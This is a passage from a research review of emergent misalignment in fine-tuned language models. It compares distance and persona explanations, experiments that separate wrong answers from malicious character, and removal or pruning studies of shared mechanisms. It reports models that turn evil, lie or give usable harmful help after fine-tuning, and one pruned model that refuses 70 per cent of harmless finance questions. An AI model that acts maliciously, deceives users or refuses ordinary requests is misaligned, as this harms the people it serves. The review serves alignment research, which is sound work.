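A relation of this kind can predict one-way transfer without involving any hierarchy. Suppose that all activations have length 1 and that the cosine of the angle between the average activations for two sets of prompts is 0.8. The more the activations in a set differ in direction, the shorter their average is. Suppose this length is 0.9 for coding prompts and 0.6 for everyday questions, which are more varied. The mean cosine distance from everyday questions to the coding average is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, while the distance from coding prompts to the everyday average is only 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

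With these invented numbers, if misalignment depended only on distance, it would spread more from everyday questions to code (the missing reverse experiment) than from code to everyday questions (the original experiment). The difference would come entirely from how varied the two sets are, and neither set would need to contain the other's features.

### Distance or persona?

The main rival explanation is the persona account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* says that misalignment spreads because harmful fine-tuning strengthens internal features that represent a misaligned character. This is close to a nested view of values, because bad medical advice and insecure code would both express one broader disposition.

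*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests this idea by comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil, either by an instruction or by eight examples of evil answers. By the paper's reasoning, all of these models should behave alike if fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil answers, measured on an unfiltered set of prompts.

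| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Told to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Shown eight evil answers | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Evil instructions produced a strong negative trend with distance in Olmo, as fine-tuning did, but a strong positive one in Gemma. The researchers conclude that evil instructions produce no trend because the average is −0.08, but that average combines these two opposite trends.

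The comparison is also not a fair test of the persona account, because an instruction to be evil is present in every prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has only the question to trigger the persona. Fine-tuning might make an evil persona more likely mainly in situations that resemble the training data, in which case harm would also decrease as prompts became less similar to that data. The coding prompt in *Conditional misalignment* might work this way.

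Changing the format of the data gives stronger evidence against a single persona. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as short programs that returned the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. Misalignment was 52.5 per cent lower on average in the code format. If the content of the training data determined the persona, both versions should have produced much the same one. The misalignment directions also differed between formats. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and its own code version had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

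These findings agree with those of Askin and colleagues, who also found that the form of the request mattered more than its subject. They are easier to reconcile with several evil personas than with one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* already allows for some variety, because models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and those trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful actions. Domingues and colleagues found similar variety. Among pairs of models with the same misalignment rate on the standard questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in the shift of at least one of the eight behaviours. Many of those pairs probably had rates of zero, so some of this variety may only reflect behaviour that the standard questions miss.

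Adding a random token or two to the end of a question changed the evil score by 50 to 75 points between the most and least harmful versions. Distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12), while a direction fitted to predict evil answers predicted it better (0.53 to 0.75). Something in the activations therefore matters besides closeness to the training data, but it is also not obvious why a stable character would respond to a random token.

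A better test would use pairs of prompts equally distant from the training data, only one of which invites the model to reveal a persona, for example by asking what it would do with unlimited power. If only distance matters, both prompts should produce equally harmful answers after fine-tuning, provided they leave equal room for harm. If fine-tuning strengthens a persona, the question about power should produce more harmful answers. A third explanation is based on the intentions that the training data imply. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have so far tested these rival explanations on different models and datasets, so none of the existing results settles which is correct.

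## Experiments that separate wrong answers from bad character

Bad medical advice is both false and harmful, so a model that becomes malicious after training on it could be responding to either. Researchers have tried to separate the two by training some models on wrong answers and others on answers written in the voice of a malicious character. They then test the models' competence (what they know or can do) and their values (what they tend to pursue or recommend).

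| | Tested on competence | Tested on values |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong answers | Direct effect | Transfer from competence to values |
| Trained on a malicious character | Transfer from values to competence | Direct effect |

Suppose training a model on wrong answers made it malicious, but training it to be malicious left its knowledge intact. Transfer would then run only from competence to values, which might mean values sit above competence in a hierarchy.

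### Evil answers and incorrect advice

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. The hallucinating assistant invented facts with great confidence. Each character gave 6,000 answers per subject. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, and fine-tuned other copies on incorrect advice that OpenAI had written for an earlier study.

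GPT-4.1-mini then scored the models' responses from 0 to 100 for how evil they were, ignoring responses that were merely wrong or rude. Training on evil answers produced strong misalignment in both models, while training on incorrect advice produced almost none. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the models trained on evil answers scored about the same as the originals, and those trained on incorrect advice scored lower.

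Each kind of training in Su and colleagues' experiments mainly affected its own column of the table, so the results do not show one-way transfer. They are closer to a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs A but not B and another impairs B but not A. Researchers usually take that pattern as a sign that two abilities are separate, so it is odd evidence that one controls the other. Yet Su and colleagues conclude that character is a "latent control variable" that governs how a model behaves across tasks.

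The two datasets differ in accuracy as well as malice. When a user asked about ankle pain after cold showers, the evil assistant correctly named poor circulation, inflammation and nerve trouble as possible causes, then recommended letting the pain get worse. If most of the evil answers were like this, the models learned few false facts from them, and steady MMLU scores would be expected. A better design would vary accuracy and malice separately, using answers that are true and kind, true and malicious, false but well meant, and false and malicious.

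Another experiment by Su and colleagues separates wrong answers from bad character less clearly. They combined 100 harmful instructions with prompts that appealed to each trained character. The evil models gave usable harmful help in 76 per cent (Llama) and 81 per cent (Qwen) of cases, and the hallucinating models did so in 72 and 81 per cent. The original models never exceeded 1 per cent. Training a model to invent facts therefore weakened its refusals about as much as training it to be evil. However, the prompts differed between characters, and the researchers did not test models fine-tuned on ordinary answers, although such fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse.

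### Why OpenAI found misalignment from incorrect advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI study that supplied the incorrect advice, reports a very different result. The researchers generated correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. All the incorrect sets, including those on mathematics and science, caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. In several subjects, reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate advice also misaligned the reasoning model o3-mini.

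The two teams' definitions of misalignment cannot explain their disagreement, since their instructions to the grader share most of their wording, but they did count misaligned responses differently. OpenAI used GPT-4o to grade responses from 1 to 5, counted 4 and 5 as misaligned, and replaced incoherent or absurd responses with new ones. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same set of responses in several ways and obtained misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. Differences in counting could therefore make mild misalignment look like none, but they probably could not hide strong misalignment.

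Model size is not a good explanation either. Askin and colleagues used harmful advice to misalign Llama and Qwen models about the same size as those Su and colleagues trained.

The amount of training differed greatly. OpenAI went through 6,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 94 updates. Su and colleagues went through their data three times in batches of two, or about 9,000 updates for a dataset of that size. So much training might explain the lower MMLU scores, although the evil models had the same amount without losing knowledge. It would not obviously prevent misalignment.

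The test questions may matter most. OpenAI used 44 questions likely to elicit misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Su and colleagues describe their questions only as diverse. If many were ordinary requests, a model trained on incorrect advice would have had few chances to give malicious answers, whereas a model trained to be evil in every answer would have given them anyway. Testing Su and colleagues' models on OpenAI's 44 questions would be a simple way to check this.

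### Both kinds of data on the same eight models

Domingues and colleagues included six of OpenAI's incorrect-advice datasets and a different collection of evil answers in their benchmark. Incorrect financial advice produced an average misalignment rate of 18 per cent on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, so OpenAI's data can misalign open-weight models too.

The benchmark also measured three capabilities: solving mathematical word problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The table gives the average change over the eight models, in percentage points.

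| Training data | Word problems | Science questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil character | −6.1 | −4.1 | +0.4 |
| Incorrect car advice | −3.6 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Incorrect career advice | −3.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Incorrect education advice | −2.8 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Incorrect financial advice | −4.6 | −4.1 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect legal advice | −5.6 | −10.6 | −0.3 |
| Incorrect science answers | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.6 |

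These results do not reproduce the contrast that Su and colleagues found. Evil answers lowered scores on word problems slightly more than any of the incorrect advice did. On the science questions, the test most like MMLU, they lowered scores more than incorrect advice about cars or careers, two of the three subjects that Su and colleagues used. The differences on word problems are small, given that the test had 200 questions and each model was trained only once. The evil and science datasets included scientific topics, so Domingues and colleagues leave the science scores of models trained on them out of comparisons between datasets.

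Misalignment can also be hard to tell apart from lost capability. For example, a model that has forgotten a fact may seem to be lying about it. To check for this, the researchers also trained models on good answers, mostly to the same questions. They then compared the models on hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, which graders score against a reference answer.

| | Trained on bad answers | Trained on good answers |
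|---|---|---|
| Average change in capability | −1.36 points | +0.14 points |
| Average rise in the four behaviours, as a share of headroom | 26.1% | −2.3% |

A difference of 1.5 points in capability is too small to explain such a large difference in behaviour. Across individual models and datasets, changes in capability also correlated only weakly with changes in the four behaviours (between −0.04 and −0.27). This is good evidence that lost capability does not cause most of the misalignment, at least on average. The evidence is less convincing for the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, which lost 6.7 points of capability.

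The control does not rule out a habit of giving wrong answers, which a model could acquire without losing knowledge or becoming malicious. Training on wrong mathematics lowered the word-problem score by 22.6 points but barely changed the other two capability scores, and the trained models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The models might still have been able to solve the word problems, because a capability score depends on both what a model can do and what it has learned to write.

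The benchmark also doesn't show whether training on evil answers makes a model give false answers to factual questions. To keep the test separate from the training data, the researchers removed any question on a subject that the evil answers had touched on. Only 24 of the 400 hallucination questions remained, too few for them to report a result.

The results also do not show that bad character is a single disposition. One component explained 77.5 per cent of the variation in the eight behaviours, but the researchers had first removed the average differences between datasets. The component may therefore mostly reflect that some models change more than others whatever the data, rather than a common cause.

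### When the model knows the answer is wrong

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) argue that misalignment depends on whether a model still disbelieves the answers it has been trained to give. They had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer at the mildest level was Madrid, and one at the most extreme level was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

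They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the highest. The 4 per cent may not mean much, since Gupta and colleagues found rates of 4.5 and 5.9 per cent in a Llama model after training it on odd but harmless data. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the trained answers were less believable to the original model. MMLU scores hardly changed, apart from a small drop after some of the trivia training.

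After training, the model gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned the true answer a higher probability. The training evidently changed the model's answers more than its knowledge. Because competence was largely intact in these models, it is a little misleading to describe their misalignment as transfer from competence to values.

Two other findings fit less well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found slightly more misalignment after subtly incorrect advice than after obviously incorrect advice. This may be partly because OpenAI discarded absurd responses, which were more common after training on obvious errors. Domingues and colleagues found no misaligned answers to the eight questions after training on wrong mathematics. They used a fifth of the learning rate in *Knowingly Wrong*, and they trained on answers that another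 model had written.

### One false fact in two versions

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They used twelve facts that the model already believed, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and made three training sets for each. The first stated the true outcome. For the second, instructed-false, they told the model writing the answers to respond incorrectly and never admit it. For the third, immersive-false, they described to that model a world in which the false outcome was true and told it that it knew this. They removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only questions and answers.

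They then used a linear probe for truthfulness to measure how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

A positive value means that the probe still scores the true version higher. Among the instructed-false models, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and at 0.77 on a second set. The immersive-false models mostly had negative values and were less misaligned than the instructed-false models for all twelve facts on the first set of questions and for eleven on the second. Surviving belief does not fully explain this difference, because the instructed-false models were usually more misaligned even at the same level of surviving belief.

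The researchers checked capability for two of the facts, Brexit and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. They labelled the training sets true, flip and wrong, where "wrong" appears to be instructed-false and "flip" is probably immersive-false. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's in every case, so lost knowledge cannot explain the misalignment. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower after training on the wrong set than on the true set. Willingness to help with harmful requests stayed very low, though it was higher than with the true set for Brexit and lower for cannabis.

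The difference between the two false versions may also come from how the researchers produced them. A model that had been told to deceive wrote the instructed-false answers, and the same model then learned from them. Askin and colleagues found with their student models that a disposition can pass through text that looks innocent. A simple word-count classifier told the two false versions apart 89 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time on a fact it had not seen. The two versions therefore did not differ in any obvious wording shared across facts, although a language model might pick up subtler traces.

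A more direct test would use facts the model has no beliefs about. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues began with twenty facts but dropped eight because they concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had never believed the true version. Training the model on false claims about those events would make it mistaken without contradicting anything it believed. If their explanation is right, this training should cause little misalignment even when the answers come from a model instructed to deceive.

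### Why a recognised error differs from a mistake

A model trained on an error it cannot recognise learns only a false fact. If it can recognise the error, the example is also evidence about the kind of writer who would give that answer. Language models learn to predict text by many writers, and an honest writer seldom says something obviously false.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives probability p to the one in the training data being true. Suppose also that honest writers give whichever answer is true and liars give the other. Seeing the answer then multiplies the odds that the writer is a liar by

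(1 − p) / p.

If p is 0.5, the odds do not change. If p is 0.4, one example raises them by a factor of 1.5, and ten independent examples by a factor of about 58. If p is 0.01, one example raises them by a factor of 99. A story that makes the false fact believable raises p during training, so each later example is weaker evidence of lying. This fits the lower misalignment of the immersive-false models.

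The calculation supports an inference of lying, but not necessarily of malice. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism were the traits that increased most inside the model in the experiments with five levels of wrongness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that obviously incorrect advice tended to activate features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, as well as one for a toxic persona. Some models may therefore have learned to imitate a liar or a joker more than someone who enjoys causing harm.

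Training a model on answers it disbelieves might instead teach it to say the opposite of what it thinks is right, an explanation that doesn't involve character. Asked for a quick way to make money, such a model might recommend robbing a bank because it considers this bad advice. We could test this by asking for help harming someone else. A malicious model should give help that works, while a model that inverts its beliefs should give help that it expects to fail.

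### Which structure fits the results?

The results so far fill the original table unevenly.

| | Competence | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | MMLU fell (Su and colleagues) or barely changed (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues); word problems fell by 2.8 to 5.6 points after incorrect advice (Domingues and colleagues) | Almost no misalignment (Su and colleagues), broad misalignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*), or 4 to over 60 per cent depending on wrongness (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues) |
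| Malicious character | MMLU barely changed (Su and colleagues); word problems fell by 6.1 points (Domingues and colleagues) | Strong misalignment (Su and colleagues) |

If competence and values were completely separate, fine-tuning on one should not affect the other, beyond the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. Su and colleagues' results fit this prediction best. But training on harmless wrong answers misaligned models in two other studies, and the models in *Knowingly Wrong* kept nearly all of their knowledge. Competence and values could still be completely separate only if a habit such as inverting beliefs explains those results.

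If values control how a model uses its competence, a model with a malicious character should keep its knowledge but give false answers whenever they serve its aims. For example, it might answer a biology exam correctly and still mislead a patient. A steady MMLU score is consistent with this but is only weak evidence for it, because a multiple-choice exam gives a malicious character little reason to lie. The account also does not by itself explain why wrong answers affect values, since it does not require them to.

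OpenAI tested transfer from values to competence more directly by strengthening individual features inside GPT-4o. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. However, it also led the model to assign higher probability to the text of every incorrect-advice dataset and lower probability to the text of almost every correct-advice one. A malicious character might therefore favour bad advice without distorting facts in general, which is roughly what selective control would look like.

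If wrong answers are evidence of bad character, they should cause misalignment mainly when the model recognises them as wrong, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. This account also makes a prediction about the reverse direction, from bad character to wrong answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 writers are well-meaning and give a false answer 2 per cent of the time, while the other 100 are malicious and do so 30 per cent of the time. If each writer answers one question, we would expect 48 false answers, 30 of them from malicious writers.

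| What the model learns about a writer | What becomes more likely | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's answer is false | The writer is malicious | 10% | 62.5% | 6.25 |
| The writer is malicious | The writer's answer is false | 4.8% | 30% | 6.25 |

The two ratios are always equal, by Bayes' theorem. The gains in percentage points differ only because malice and false answers are not equally common. If malicious writers were no more likely than others to give false answers, a false answer would be no evidence of malice. So if training on wrong answers made models malicious but training on malicious examples never made them less truthful, that would count against this account, at least in its simple form.

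Wrong answers and evil answers may be typical of different characters. A villain in fiction is often well informed, while a liar or a satirist says false things by definition. OpenAI's feature experiments give this some support, since strengthening the feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors and strengthening the toxic-persona feature did not. Training a model on a dishonest or sarcastic character should then reduce its truthfulness much more than training it on an evil one, even if its multiple-choice probabilities still favor the correct answers. Transfer from competence to values could therefore appear one-way because researchers chose an evil character for the reverse experiment, even if neither competence nor values contains the other.

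## Interventions that remove or edit the suspected shared mechanism

Transfer between two tasks shows that they have something in common, but this may only be an answering habit or a quirk of the data. To look more directly for a shared part of the network, researchers can find a part that the model relies on for task A, remove it, and check whether the model gets worse at task B. If it does, and removing other parts of the same size doesn't have this effect, the model probably needs that part for both tasks.

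### The argument from necessity

The argument is weaker when B still works after the removal, because B may use the shared part without depending on it much. In the earlier example with two features, task A uses only g, and task B uses both g and s. Deleting g reduces performance on A to chance. On B, the distance between right and wrong answers shrinks only from 3.16 units to 3, and the AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Kumaran and colleagues had a similar problem when they patched the error-detection signal, because a neighbouring token carried some of the same information.

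It is also hard to tell nesting from partial overlap by removing features. If task A's features are a subset of task B's, removing A's features should impair B, at least if B depends on them, and removing B's features should impair A, because they include all of A's. But each removal would also impair the other task if the two tasks shared only some features and each had others of its own.

### A common misalignment direction

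In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction. The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = average activations on misaligned answers − average activations on aligned answers.

The directions from different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two removal experiments from that work. Deleting the direction at every layer cut one model's misalignment rate from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Deleting it only from what the fine-tuned parameters added to the network cut the rate to 13 per cent. Most of the effect therefore seems to arise indirectly, as later layers process what fine-tuning changed.

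Soligo and colleagues also used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in others, which is the more relevant test of a shared mechanism. They acknowledged that misalignment might still involve several dimensions. All their models were fine-tuned from the same original model, which could explain some of the agreement.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested the claim on a wider range of datasets, including one that contained unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The paper also proposed distance from the training data as a predictor of misalignment.

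| Model | Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

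The directions are similar when both datasets are conversational, even if one contains dangerous advice and the other only odd opinions. They may therefore partly capture the style of the answers. The low cosines are weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ, because Ying and colleagues found that nearly perpendicular probes can still transfer well.

The removal experiment that increased misalignment is more informative. Deleting the medical Olmo model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but deleting the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. The paper does not report the reverse test on the insecure-code model, so this is not evidence of one-way transfer. The paper also reports no comparison with a random direction.

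The rise is surprising, because deleting a direction nearly perpendicular to the medical one should barely change the activations along the medical direction. One possible reason is that deletion sets the activations along the chosen direction to zero, which may be an unusual value. Suppose the medical model's aligned answers average −5 along the code direction and its misaligned answers average −3. Deletion would then move every answer to 0, which is further towards misalignment than the misaligned average.

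If that is what happened, the code direction does affect misalignment in the medical model, and the two models share more than the cosine suggests. If deleting a random direction had the same effect, the rise would be a side effect of disturbing the network. Either way, deleting a misalignment direction found in one model does not reliably suppress misalignment in another.

### Moving attention heads between models

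Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components instead of a shared direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. In each copy, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

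| Copy trained on | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sporting advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, but each copy lost its own five heads, so the result does not show that the copies use them in the same way. To test that, Haseeb and Tahir moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. They used the average log-probability per token to measure how strongly a copy preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The table shows how much the heads from each source raised this preference, compared with the same heads from the original model.

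| Heads taken from | Placed in medical | Placed in financial | Placed in sporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Financial | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Sporting | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Haseeb and Tahir report these effects as percentages of the effect of the target's own heads. The medical heads recovered 59 per cent of the effect in the financial copy, while the financial heads recovered 110 per cent in the medical copy. The raw effect was larger for the medical heads, at 0.070 against 0.058 for the financial heads. The percentages look like one-way transfer from financial to medical because the medical copy's own heads have only about half the effect of the financial copy's, so they are easier to match. With only nine test prompts, there is no good reason to call either direction stronger.

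### Removing parameters that produce harmful text

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, removed individual parameters, a method known as pruning. They began with a set of harmful requests and answers, and scored each parameter W by

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(answer | request),

averaged over the examples. Setting W to zero changes the loss L by roughly −I(W). If W is 0.02 and the gradient is −3, for example, the score is −0.06, and removing the parameter raises the loss by about 0.06. The harmful answer becomes less likely, so the parameter was helping to produce it.

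Orgad and colleagues set to zero the parameters with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions. They removed about 0.0005 per cent of all parameters, or 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. This greatly reduced harmful output in three models from the Llama and Qwen families, while accuracy on trivia fell by only about 4 percentage points in the two smaller ones. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size had almost no effect.

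They also selected parameters using one kind of harmful text, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. Pruning for any one kind substantially reduced the others, so the effect ran in both directions. This is good evidence that different kinds of harmful text depend on some of the same parameters, but it doesn't suggest that one kind contains another.

Models that had lost the parameters for producing harmful text still refused harmful requests, and models that had lost the parameters for refusing could still produce harmful text, which is a double dissociation. But losing the parameters for harmful text made the Llama model much worse at judging when to refuse. It refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, compared with 2 per cent before.

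### Producing, explaining and knowing

Orgad and colleagues also asked models to explain why a request was harmful, which is closer to a test of competence. In the table, harmful text is scored from 0 to 1 and explanation quality from 1 to 5.

| Parameters removed | Harmful text (Llama) | Explanations (Llama) | Harmful text (Qwen 14B) | Explanations (Qwen 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
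| Those for producing harmful text | 0.04 | 4.2 | 0.00 | 3.9 |
| Those for explaining harm | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 3.7 |

In Llama, removing the parameters for explaining harm also eliminated harmful text, but removing those for harmful text left explanations mostly intact. Without the parameters for explaining harm, Llama's replies to harmful requests were largely incoherent, so the low score for harmful text probably reflects a general failure to write sensibly about these subjects. The apparent asymmetry therefore may not mean that producing harmful text uses everything that explaining it does, and more. The test conditions for harmful text also differed somewhat between the rows.

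The pattern did not recur in Qwen, where removing the parameters for explaining harm raised the score for harmful text. Removing the parameters for harmful text also lowered the score for Qwen's explanations by 1.1 points, almost as much as removing the parameters for explaining harm (1.3 points). Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful text is distinct from understanding it, but the two are not clearly separate in this model.

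The asymmetry was more consistent for factual knowledge. In all three models, removing parameters for answering trivia questions reduced harmful output roughly in line with factual accuracy. Removing the parameters for harmful text had much less effect on factual accuracy. This makes sense if writing harmful instructions requires general knowledge, but recalling that knowledge doesn't involve whatever is specific to producing harmful text.

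The selection method probably exaggerates this asymmetry. In both searches, Orgad and colleagues protected parameters important for ordinary instructions, many of which require facts. When they searched for factual parameters, they did not protect those important for harmful text. A search that protected them might find some factual parameters that could be removed without affecting harmful output.

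### Preventing misalignment from spreading

Orgad and colleagues then applied pruning to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad medical, financial or sporting advice and had it answer another 1,000 questions of the same kind. They used these answers to choose which parameters to remove from the original model. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice and counted its misaligned answers to questions on other subjects.

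Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment when both steps used the same subject, and in most cases it worked about as well when they used different subjects. Removing random parameters had no such effect. Sharing among the three subjects therefore seems to be broadly mutual here too, rather than one-way.

The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. On the questions the researchers had used to choose which parameters to prune, they gave bad advice about as often as unpruned fine-tuned models. So misalignment did not fall simply because pruning prevented the models from learning.

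This result is hard to reconcile with a simple nested account in which bad medical advice is just one expression of a general harmful disposition. On that account, removing the parameters the disposition requires should also make bad advice harder to learn. But the models were fine-tuned after pruning, so they could have learned to give bad advice in another way. The removed parameters might still be necessary for bad advice in an unpruned model.

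The parameters that spread misalignment also seem to differ from those used to answer harmful requests. Removing the second set reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. The "unified mechanism" in the paper's title therefore describes different kinds of harmful text better than harmful behaviour in general.

### Choosing between context and memory

A prompt sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied how the stated authority of a false claim affects whether the model follows the prompt or its training. Qwen2.5-7B was much more likely to answer "purple" when the prompt said that the grass is "definitely" purple than when it presented this as an unverified rumour.

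The researchers first averaged the model's activations on high-authority and low-authority prompts in which the claim was true. The difference between the averages gave them an authority direction. They then took matching prompts with a false claim and exchanged the activations along that direction, leaving everything else as it was. If s is the direction, with length 1, the activations for the low-authority prompt become

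h_low + (s·h_high − s·h_low) s,

and the high-authority prompt receives the opposite change. Shih and colleagues repeated the exchange at eight layers and measured how much of the original difference in behaviour it closed. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means that the difference disappeared, and 2 means that the two kinds of prompt completely swapped behaviour.

They did this for questions about colours and for questions about what objects are made of, using directions from both tasks.

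| Direction learned from | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.736 | 0.085 |
| Materials | 0.214 | 0.574 |

A direction borrowed from the other task had much less effect than the task's own direction. The material direction had 29 per cent of the colour direction's effect on the colour task, while the colour direction had 15 per cent of the material direction's effect on the material task. The borrowed material direction's effect was also 0.199 larger than that of the best of eight control directions. For the borrowed colour direction, the difference from its best control was only 0.043, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

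The asymmetry is probably real for these two directions, but the overlap between them does not explain it. If the angle between them is θ, exchanging activations along the borrowed direction moves them by only cos θ times the full difference, and only cos θ of that movement lies along the task's own direction. If behaviour responds in proportion, the borrowed direction keeps cos²θ of the effect whichever way it transfers. The difference between 29 and 15 per cent must therefore come from something else, such as an uneven response to small changes or the way changes build up over eight layers.

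In another experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the material direction but set the activations along it to values from colour prompts. This closed 0.684 of the difference, compared with 0.077 when they broke the link between the values and authority. The two tasks may therefore represent authority on similar scales but along different directions. If so, deleting one task's direction would miss much of what they share. But the average value for each level of authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the experiment may show little more than that "high" and "low" mean the same thing in both tasks.

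Shih and colleagues also found that a direction can work as a probe across tasks but have little effect on behaviour. Authority directions transferred almost perfectly as probes between facts about US states and facts about countries, with AUROCs of at least 0.995 both ways. Exchanging activations along the borrowed directions, however, closed at most 0.038 of the difference. They exchanged activations at only one layer at a time, which also weakens the effect within a single task.

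An intervention can also have an effect that is not specific to the mechanism it targets. When the researchers added a second direction to the colour experiment, the exchange had about twice the effect. But pairs of directions built from shuffled authority labels had at least as large an effect in all 99 attempts, so the increase was not specific to authority.

### Necessary parts and nested parts

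A part that a model needs for two tasks may not be enough for either. Haseeb and Tahir tested this by moving the five selected heads from each fine-tuned copy into the original model. The medical heads produced about 22 per cent of the full shift towards the misalignment direction, the financial heads 48 per cent and the sporting heads 52 per cent. The heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, and the remaining parts might differ between the copies. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that removing the next most important group of parameters reduced harmful text, though by less than removing the first.

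Overlap between the selected parts is also poor evidence of nesting. Orgad and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of parameters as the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was always below 0.033 for the parameters behind producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful text, and the researchers describe these sets as largely disjoint. But two sets of 40,000 with an overlap of 0.033 would share about 2,600 parameters, whereas two random sets of that size from a model with 8 billion would usually share none. Some overlap is likely even between unrelated tasks, because the score used to select parameters multiplies by the parameter's value and therefore favours large parameters.

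Orgad and colleagues compared the same number of top-ranked parameters for each kind of harmful text. Two different sets of the same size can't be nested, because a proper subset is smaller than the set that contains it. To look for nesting, researchers would have to let the size of each set depend on how many parameters the task needs.

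## False asymmetries and stronger tests of nesting

Two tasks can rely on exactly the same features and still show one-way transfer because of how researchers chose the data or scored the answers. These artefacts are easy to see in invented examples, where the two tasks can be equivalent by design.

### Artefacts of data and scoring

Suppose practice on either of two tasks, A and B, multiplies the odds of a correct answer on the other by 2.7. Practice on A then raises a model that starts at 50 per cent on B to 73 per cent, while practice on B raises a model that starts at 95 per cent on A only to 98 per cent. Transfer is 23 percentage points from A to B and 3 from B to A, although the odds improve by the same factor in both directions.

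Something like this happened with Siboni and Rostami's term-matching exercises, where the models scored close to the maximum. Training on matching lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 2.72 points relative to an average source, while training on causal explanations changed the matching score by 0.05. The difference is statistically clear, but hardly any source could change the matching score.

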